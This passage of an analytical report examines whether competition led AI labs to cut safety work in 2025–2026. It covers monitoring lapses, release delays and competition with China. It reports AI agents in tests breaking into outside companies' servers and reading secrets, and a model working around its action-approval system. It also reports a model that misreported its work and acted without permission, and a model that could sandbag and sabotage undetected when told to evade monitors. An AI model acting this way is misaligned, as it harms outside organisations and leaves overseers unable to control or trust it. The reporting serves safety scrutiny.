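| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customer data and products were unaffected. Jackson and Ford, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

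Ordinary error explains some of the missed chances better than haste does. The people who handled the July 5 incident did not know what another team had seen in May. The staff on call in June may have misjudged a kind of alert nobody had seen before, although an OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The quick restart in July fits haste better. By July 8, three days after OpenAI opened the incident, tests were running again and agents had internet access again, although OpenAI admits that it did not yet understand what the agents' earlier behavior meant.

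In its account, OpenAI blames weaknesses in training, monitoring and the handling of warnings. It does not name a deadline as a cause, but a company facing investigations has good reason to omit one. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch date for that model cannot have been the reason for the poor monitoring. The executives' hurry may still explain why OpenAI monitored its whole system of tests poorly.

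The outside investigation could not determine whether a release schedule had affected the monitoring. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers had six days, and that OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They were studying why the models misbehaved. The emails and the first warnings came before that period, and determining the schedule's effect would have required management's messages as well as the models' records.

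### One testing company behind several intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all reported that their models had entered real organizations' systems.

| Lab | When | What resulted | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Access to three organizations' systems, including several hundred rows of data at one; a harmful program ran on 15 outside systems | A misunderstanding with a testing partner left internet access open |
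| Google | May 2026 | Access to protected systems at three companies; no damage, according to Google | A fictional target shared a real company's name, and internet access was open by mistake |
| Meta | Disclosed in August 2026 | Access to one organization's systems | A mistake by its evaluation partner |

The incidents at the three labs are not independent evidence that the industry is rushing, because all three labs used the same evaluation company, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same faults caused the Google incident and those at other labs. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed the overlap in names to human error, and *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar account of Meta's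 case. One faulty setup can affect every customer of the company that built it, so these incidents are better counted as one failure that several labs missed than as separate failures at each lab.

Careless mistakes can still result from haste. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs while they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither measure needs new science. Sabin also cites a source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Haste could explain why, but so could a long working relationship without trouble. No public document says that anyone skipped the checks to save time.

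The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, so a tester reading a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one. This makes ordinary error a more plausible explanation, since even a fairly diligent reviewer could have missed them. It also made Anthropic's practice of automatically reviewing a sample of transcripts afterward a poor substitute for monitoring all the runs as they happened.

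The companies differed in how soon they told the public. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, a week after it began its review. Meta made its announcement the following Wednesday, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July, but Google didn't confirm its three incidents until September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Competition gives a lab a reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, although a lab without competitors would also have a reason to avoid embarrassment.

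The law would not have required any of them to disclose what happened. Booth explains that California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The public therefore knows mainly about the failures that labs chose to disclose or that reporters uncovered, and a lab may have no known incidents only because it has not looked for them.

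### Anthropic's spring backlog

Anthropic has admitted to a problem more closely tied to speed than Irregular's setup error. The company vets its reinforcement learning tasks because training can teach a model to cheat if a task is broken or the model can earn its reward by cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

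Anthropic thinks that flaws of this kind contributed to the intrusions. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model would attack outside systems to complete its work, while the same model before this training, and several models already on sale, did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this behavior, but not how much they contributed to the actual incidents, in which the models had also received false information about where they were.

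Anthropic was producing tasks faster than reviewers could check them for safety, and this speed clearly caused a safety problem. Anthropic does not say why it was producing tasks so quickly. Any ambitious lab would want the additional, harder tasks that better models require, but a lab without close rivals could more easily have waited for the reviewers to catch up.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. Anthropic made these expensive decisions while competing with other labs, and before OpenAI's accident frightened the industry. They weaken the claim that competition leaves labs no room for caution, though the freeze did not cover the monitoring of outside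 tests, where the next failure happened.

Anthropic's terms for an outside inquiry are more generous than OpenAI's were. Anthropic has agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could ask about schedules.

### Staff who complained, resigned or lost their jobs

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. After talks with top leaders and the board, some of these staff believed that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice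 velocity for security".

Unlike the emails, this testimony mentions rivals by name. But it concerns how well OpenAI protected its code and research from theft, not how it tested models, and the remarks about rivals are employees' own conclusions rather than what executives told them. If security was already lax before ChatGPT, as the early dates suggest, part of the cause may be the habits of a young company, which competition may have made harder to change. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security, and one of Reuters' sources said that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work in August 2026.

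Two people who left that autumn criticized their employers more broadly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

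Robinson's departure deserves more weight than most because the person in charge of the safety reports would know if OpenAI had rushed them. In his reported criticism, however, he objects to the culture and does not identify a test that OpenAI shortened or a report that it published too early. People who resign in protest give up a well-paid job, which suggests that they are sincere but does not show that they are right about the cause.

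The most disputed case is OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and argues that talking to METR was part of his job.

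Both sides could be describing the same conduct, because an employee who gives an outside evaluator more than the rules allow may be breaking a legitimate rule while doing useful safety work. Without the messages, an outsider can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it as strictly to other staff. Neither account involves a release date, so the firings are not evidence that a deadline shortened any test.

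The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The Times learned of the emails because OpenAI employees were willing to talk. If fewer are willing now, less evidence of rushed safety work may reach the public, and a lack of such stories will be weaker evidence that labs have stopped rushing.

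### How closely each item is tied to competition

The items below run from the most direct evidence to the least.

| Evidence | Did a lab omit useful safety work? | Was it to meet a date? | Was a rival the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI emails about monitoring | Yes; OpenAI confirms the monitors were not running | Yes, according to the Times | Not stated |
| OpenAI test times, April 2025 | Yes, according to eight testers; OpenAI defends its balance | Yes, according to testers | Alleged, without documents |
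| Staff complaints about OpenAI's security | Yes, according to staff; OpenAI disagrees | No particular date | Yes, in the staff's opinion |
| Testers' complaints, July 2026 | Probably, but the lab is unknown | Implied | Not shown |
| Anthropic's unvetted training tasks | Yes; Anthropic admits it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Intrusions during Irregular's tests | Yes; Anthropic admits that basic checks were missing | Not shown | Not shown |
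| Resignations and firings, autumn 2026 | No particular omission | No | Not shown |
| Bunched releases, autumn 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Possible |

No item has a documented "yes" in every column. The emails come closest, with only a fairly small step left undocumented. OpenAI was losing money, its rivals were releasing strong models every few months, and its own staff thought that leaders were preoccupied with keeping up. A late release would therefore have hurt it more than a company with no competitors. Competition probably made OpenAI's executives less willing to wait, but the evidence for this is circumstantial and concerns only one company.

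The amount of evidence against each lab depends partly on how much is public, so it is a poor basis for ranking them. The Times and Reuters had sources inside OpenAI, and OpenAI published a long account of its worst failure. Much less is public about how Google and Meta decide when a test is finished, and the material cited here doesn't show whether their staff sent similar warnings.

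## Models that were delayed, restricted or withheld

Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back at least four models that customers wanted, each time giving safety as a reason. This is enough to reject the simplest account of racing, in which labs care only about beating their rivals and sell every finished model as soon as they can. How much the labs gave up is less clear, because most of the delays lasted only weeks and the labs often kept using the models themselves.

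### OpenAI's open-weight model

In July 2025, Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years for at least the second time, about a week before its expected release. According to AINews, he said OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* also quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

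Waiting put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI was releasing powerful open models at the time. But the same competition may also have given OpenAI a reason to improve a model that might compare badly, and Altman's statement doesn't rule that out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, less than four weeks after he announced the delay.

### Claude Mythos

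Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. No threshold in its safety framework required this. The restriction mostly protected people with no connection to Anthropic, whose computers might otherwise have been broken into. Competition gives a lab little reason to protect such people, so this is the best single piece of evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety.

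The general public waited nine weeks, until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said it was confident in its new guardrails. The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing (Goldman, 2026). The timing invites suspicion because a lab about to sell shares wants its best model earning money, but Anthropic had also changed the product. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when a request trips Fable 5's safeguards, the model either refuses it or passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it catch misuse.

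Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass method. Fable 5 was back in use by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters.

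Anthropic had no choice about that suspension, so it is not evidence of whether the company would hold back a model voluntarily. Other cases are harder to classify. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. A staged release may therefore reflect a lab's own judgment, a government request, or a wish to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received.

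### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI documented its handling of GPT-6 Astra more fully than any other delay. The dates below come from its own announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability, and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
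| August 18 | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause; its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts that run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Staged release begins, 27 days after the first announcement |

The pause in training and the delay of the release had partly different causes. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September account, OpenAI said that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the systems used for training. So OpenAI paused partly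 to keep a written promise and partly in response to an accident. Keeping the promise is better evidence of restraint, because any company might stop work after such an embarrassing accident.

OpenAI says that straight after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The company describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

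The run that restarted on August 28 was not needed for the September release. The larger runs that OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the stoppage did slow the development of new capabilities, but by no more than about six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

The staged release of GPT-6 Astra was also quick. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted only the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for longer.

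### The safeguards and the risks that remained

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Its main evidence for the safeguards against misuse came from jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers risky, and extended its monitoring of those accounts across separate conversations.

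The share of requests that got through fell sharply, from 41% to 8.5%, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would get through about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past separate filters, so the 59% figure is not an estimate of how often attacks on Astra succeed. It does show why the refusal rate alone could not justify the release.

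OpenAI built tests for unrequested actions, modeled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and tempting ways to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

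OpenAI also runs automated monitors while customers use Astra. They check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorized. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds 20% overhead. At that rate, work that would occupy 1,000 chips needs about 1,200, and the expense continues long after any release delay has ended. OpenAI warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

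The most worrying remaining risk concerned those monitors. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this under instruction, and that it seems unable to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. But OpenAI was still relying on monitoring for its most dangerous model to date, even though it had found this model harder to monitor than the last.

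### Whether four weeks was enough

The number of weeks is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI did in them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI had also been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, so the 27 days don't cover all of the work.

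The rate at which testers find new problems would be a better measure. If they find 12 ways around the safeguards in the first week, then 7, 3 and 1, they are probably running out of easy ones. If they are still finding 8 a week in the fourth week, it is too early to stop. On September 1, two days before the release, OpenAI said it was "performing a new wave of red-teaming", so it judged the safeguards sufficient before that round of simulated attacks had ended. An outside assessor could check the weekly counts without publishing the attacks, and after the release could count the serious bypasses that testers had missed.

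In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. A later review found earlier unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again, less than a month after restarting its large training run.

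The time OpenAI took in August was therefore too short to ensure protection inside the company. The failure does not show that the safeguards against outside misuse were inadequate, because those are separate systems. A month with little reported misuse would not show that those safeguards work either, because attackers might have found cheap open models sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

According to the dates in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI paused training for the second time in the same week that it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The following Monday, September 28, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

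The OpenAI model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse in two other respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while Ray and Zeff report that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

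OpenAI's researchers raised concerns and the company acted on them before launch, which is how internal testing should work. In the spring, by contrast, executives answered warnings about monitoring by citing the release schedule. The decision also shows that a good test result for one model does not guarantee a good result for the next. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model three and a half weeks earlier, and the next version did worse on the same kind of measure.

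But this case is weaker evidence than the Mythos case that a lab will protect outsiders at its own expense. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions harms paying customers, so a company interested only in profit might also have dropped it. The cancellation also did not delay the product line for long. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

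### Anthropic's August risk report

On August 14, a week after OpenAI's first warning about Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed a pause. The companies seemed to have reversed roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more outspoken about caution.

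The companies applied different rules to somewhat different problems. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so the finding that slowed Astra would not have triggered a duty under it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber risk out of the main dangers it assesses. In its risk report, Anthropic did raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

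Anthropic's conclusion depended on its safeguards working as described, but the same report disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The danger was probably modest, since contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, but a safeguard that can be missing for eleven months is weak support for continuing. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an outside reviewer, did not think that the earlier February edition adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR was more favorable in August, when it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

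The two labs also differed less than it had seemed. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for its unreleased models for several weeks, and that some were still on hold. It had also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic had given up less in February, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards.

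Both labs slowed some training that summer after their models had entered other organizations' systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that they were competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Neither company had committed in advance to how long it would stop or let an outsider decide when it could resume.

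### Models that stay inside the company

Withholding a model protects outsiders from its misuse, unless someone steals it. It doesn't necessarily slow the growth of capabilities, because the lab can use the model to build the next one. Anthropic's April risk update for Mythos Preview says the model was "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, generating data and other work, while Anthropic offered it only to certain customers. OpenAI has said that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

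If a lab withholds a model but uses it to make its own research 20% faster, six months of work takes five and the successor arrives a month early. Withholding the model also frees chips that would have served customers. But the lab loses revenue that could have paid for more research, so withholding a model for long enough could slow a lab that depends on sales. The net effect depends on how this loss compares with the gain in research speed, and outsiders rarely have figures for either.

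Anthropic's risk report described such a model, called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used Model 2 heavily, found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2's lead on Anthropic's general index of capability was only about a month of normal progress.

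Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 should not be counted as a case of restraint. Mowshowitz thinks the model may be specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may fear helping rivals. Model 2 matters more for what it shows about how well risks are understood. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Outsiders had even less basis for judging the risks, because they could not try the model at all.

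A model can still cause harm when it is kept private, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model involved. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model worked around the system that approved its actions. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI resumed use only after rebuilding its safeguards to examine whole sequences.

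Axios reported on November 24 that some staff think their companies' strongest models are unsafe to release. Such views are a reason to keep the models from the public, and equally a reason to ask who is using them inside the company and under what controls.

### What restraint cost the labs

The table shows how long the public waited in each case for the same model or a newer one.

| Model | Held back | Next public release | Wait |
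|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | The same model, August 5, 2025 | Under 4 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026 | The same model, from September 3 | About 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November | About 7 weeks |

Even these figures may overstate the delays, since OpenAI had not given a release date for Astra before August 7. The longest wait, nine weeks, was also much shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities. A lab could withhold a model for that long without falling behind open-weight developers, though a rival at the frontier might still benefit.

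Holding Mythos back did no visible harm to Anthropic's business. Its revenue grew about three times as fast in the quarter that contained all nine weeks of the delay as in the next, even though customers had a plausible alternative in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks that April. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but Mowshowitz mentions relatively low adoption of Fable 5 after its release. This suggests that most customers were content with cheaper models and that Anthropic gave up less revenue than one would expect from the model's test scores.

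OpenAI's results are more ambiguous. Its revenue grew strongly in the quarter in which it delayed Astra, but sales stalled in October and November, when GPT-6.1 Astra would have been available. The model's absence may have contributed, but so may the strong releases from Anthropic and Google that autumn. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative when it launched Astra. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced model updates in the same week.

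There is less evidence about whether the pauses increased trust. Toner and Adler welcomed them, but they are safety specialists, and no published data show that buyers rewarded either company. Governments were not obviously reassured. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI launched Astra. Restrictions can also damage trust when a lab hides them. Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then withdrew the policy about a day after the launch.

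Employees may have influenced OpenAI's August pause more than customers did. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. Labs compete for staff as well as customers, so if Freedman is right, competition gave OpenAI a reason to slow down.

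It is unclear what OpenAI gave up by postponing its stock-market listing, since it could still raise money privately. The postponement may matter more for later decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience sustains restraint, and a private company whose backers accept years of losses can be more patient than one that reports to the stock market every quarter.

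## Competition with China and proposals to slow down together

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic chose in 2025 and 2026 lasted only weeks. A longer slowdown would need most of the leading developers to take part, and some of those are in China. The usual objection is that slowing American labs would only help Chinese ones. It has three premises:

1. China is close behind.
2. If American labs slowed down, China would take the lead.
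3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of moving fast.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants little regulation so that the US keeps its lead. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had asked the industry to slow down.

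### How far behind China is

The best public evidence of how Chinese models compare with the frontier comes from tests of open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so the best closed models can complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

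The gap looked wider for the hardest work, because in July Kimi K3 still could not build the full exploits that Claude Mythos Preview had built in April. None of these tests covers models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic had at least one model stronger than any it sold, and Chinese companies may have such models too, so the gap between the best models inside the labs could be larger or smaller than the public gap.

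Trump himself doesn't seem to accept the first premise. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that in September he said the US was "leading China by a lot" and gave this as a reason not to slow down. But in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a wide margin can take more safety precautions without losing its lead than one that is nearly level with its rival. The objection to slowing down is therefore stronger if China is close, which Trump denies.

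### Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

A permanent slowdown would eventually erase a US lead over China, while a short delay would use up only part of it. If China keeps its pace, a six-month US lead would last six months if the US stopped development and a year if it continued at half speed. If OpenAI had stopped all development during its 27-day delay of Astra, it would have used up 13% to 22% of a lead of four to seven months. Some development continued, so the actual loss was smaller.

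These figures assume that Chinese labs would keep up their speed without American models to follow, which may not be true. A follower can read published research, train on a leader's outputs and avoid approaches that failed, so some of its progress depends on the leader's. Nobody has measured how much. If a large part does, slower American development would also slow Chinese development, and the gap would shrink less than calculated.

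The US can also slow China directly by restricting exports of advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept these controls out of their September talks with China on AI incidents. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new curbs on AI chips around the time of the November summit. A country that can limit its rival's hardware has more time to test its own models, but the controls probably make the rival less willing to cooperate.

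Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn that American haste could provoke it to start. Outsiders can't see Beijing's plans well enough to be sure of this, and Chinese companies are clearly trying to catch up commercially whatever their government intends.

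Chinese developers do face safety rules. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many services to pass a security assessment and register before the public can use them. The government is therefore willing to delay a product, but the assessment focuses on political and other prohibited content. A national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, discusses cyberattacks and misuse for biological weapons, but it is voluntary. These rules seem to have had little effect on cyber misuse so far, since the safeguards of Chinese models barely hindered CAISI and AISI in their tests.

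### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the most careful reply to the third premise. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. People who want their country to race for AGI usually believe that it would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate every other country. If they are right, losing the race would be a disaster.

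Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to describe this view. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

Their main objection is that the view underestimates dangers that would also harm the winner. They list five: an AI that pursues its own goals and takes over, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war started by a country that fears losing, a cascade of disruptions, and a gradual loss of human control. If racing alone carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0, its expected payoff drops from 4 to 2.8, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing is still better if the rival races, because holding back gets 0. The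 added risk therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

The result also depends on how bad it is to come second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the rest. If second place were worth 1.5 instead of 0, and the risk of catastrophe were 30% with one racer and 50% with two, then holding back against a racing rival would be worth 1.05 and joining the race would be worth 1. Restraint would be slightly better even without an agreement. The case for racing therefore depends on guesses about how large the danger is and how bad it is to come second. Nobody knows the true values, so this example doesn't prove that racing is a mistake.

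Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out a good argument against slowing down. Safety researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing frontier development could slow safety work too. This is less convincing for cyber and biological risks, because testers are already behind on existing models.

Most of this debate concerns world domination and loss of control. For the narrower risks of misuse, the third premise has to be judged case by case. It applies best to cyberattacks by governments. If Chinese models were clearly ahead, China's intelligence services could find flaws in American systems before American defenders did. Slower development creates this danger, but delaying a public release does not if the government and software makers already have the model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

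The premise is much weaker for biology and ordinary crime. An epidemic would spread through the leading country as easily as through any other, and a criminal will use whichever model has weaker safeguards, Chinese or American.

### Do Chinese releases set American release dates?

The one report of a direct effect came in April 2025, when TechBriefly attributed OpenAI's shorter test periods partly to competitors such as DeepSeek, on thin evidence. Three months later, however, OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model while Moonshot AI was releasing strong ones. Chinese models competed most directly with that product, so a Chinese release should have hurried OpenAI the most there.

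In autumn 2026, the labs that released models within days of each other were all American. OpenAI staff who complained that management put competition ahead of security named Google and Anthropic as the competitors. Chinese models put pressure on American prices because customers can run them cheaply, and this may add to the general need for new products. A proper test of whether Chinese releases speed up American launches would compare planned and actual launch dates around each major Chinese release, but labs rarely publish their original dates.

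There is much better evidence that China is used as an argument against regulation, because companies and politicians make that argument openly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that some regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, would damage American prospects against China. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump said that working with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to govern AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

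So rivalry with China probably affects safety work mostly by weakening the rules that would apply to every American lab. This matters to the argument about competition because common rules would let labs slow down without losing ground to each other, and the rivalry makes American politicians less willing to pass them.

### How long a restriction protects anyone

Restricting a model protects people only while attackers have nothing as good. Open-weight models set the limit, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. These comparisons give some idea of how long that takes:

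| Comparison, in cyber capabilities | Delay |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
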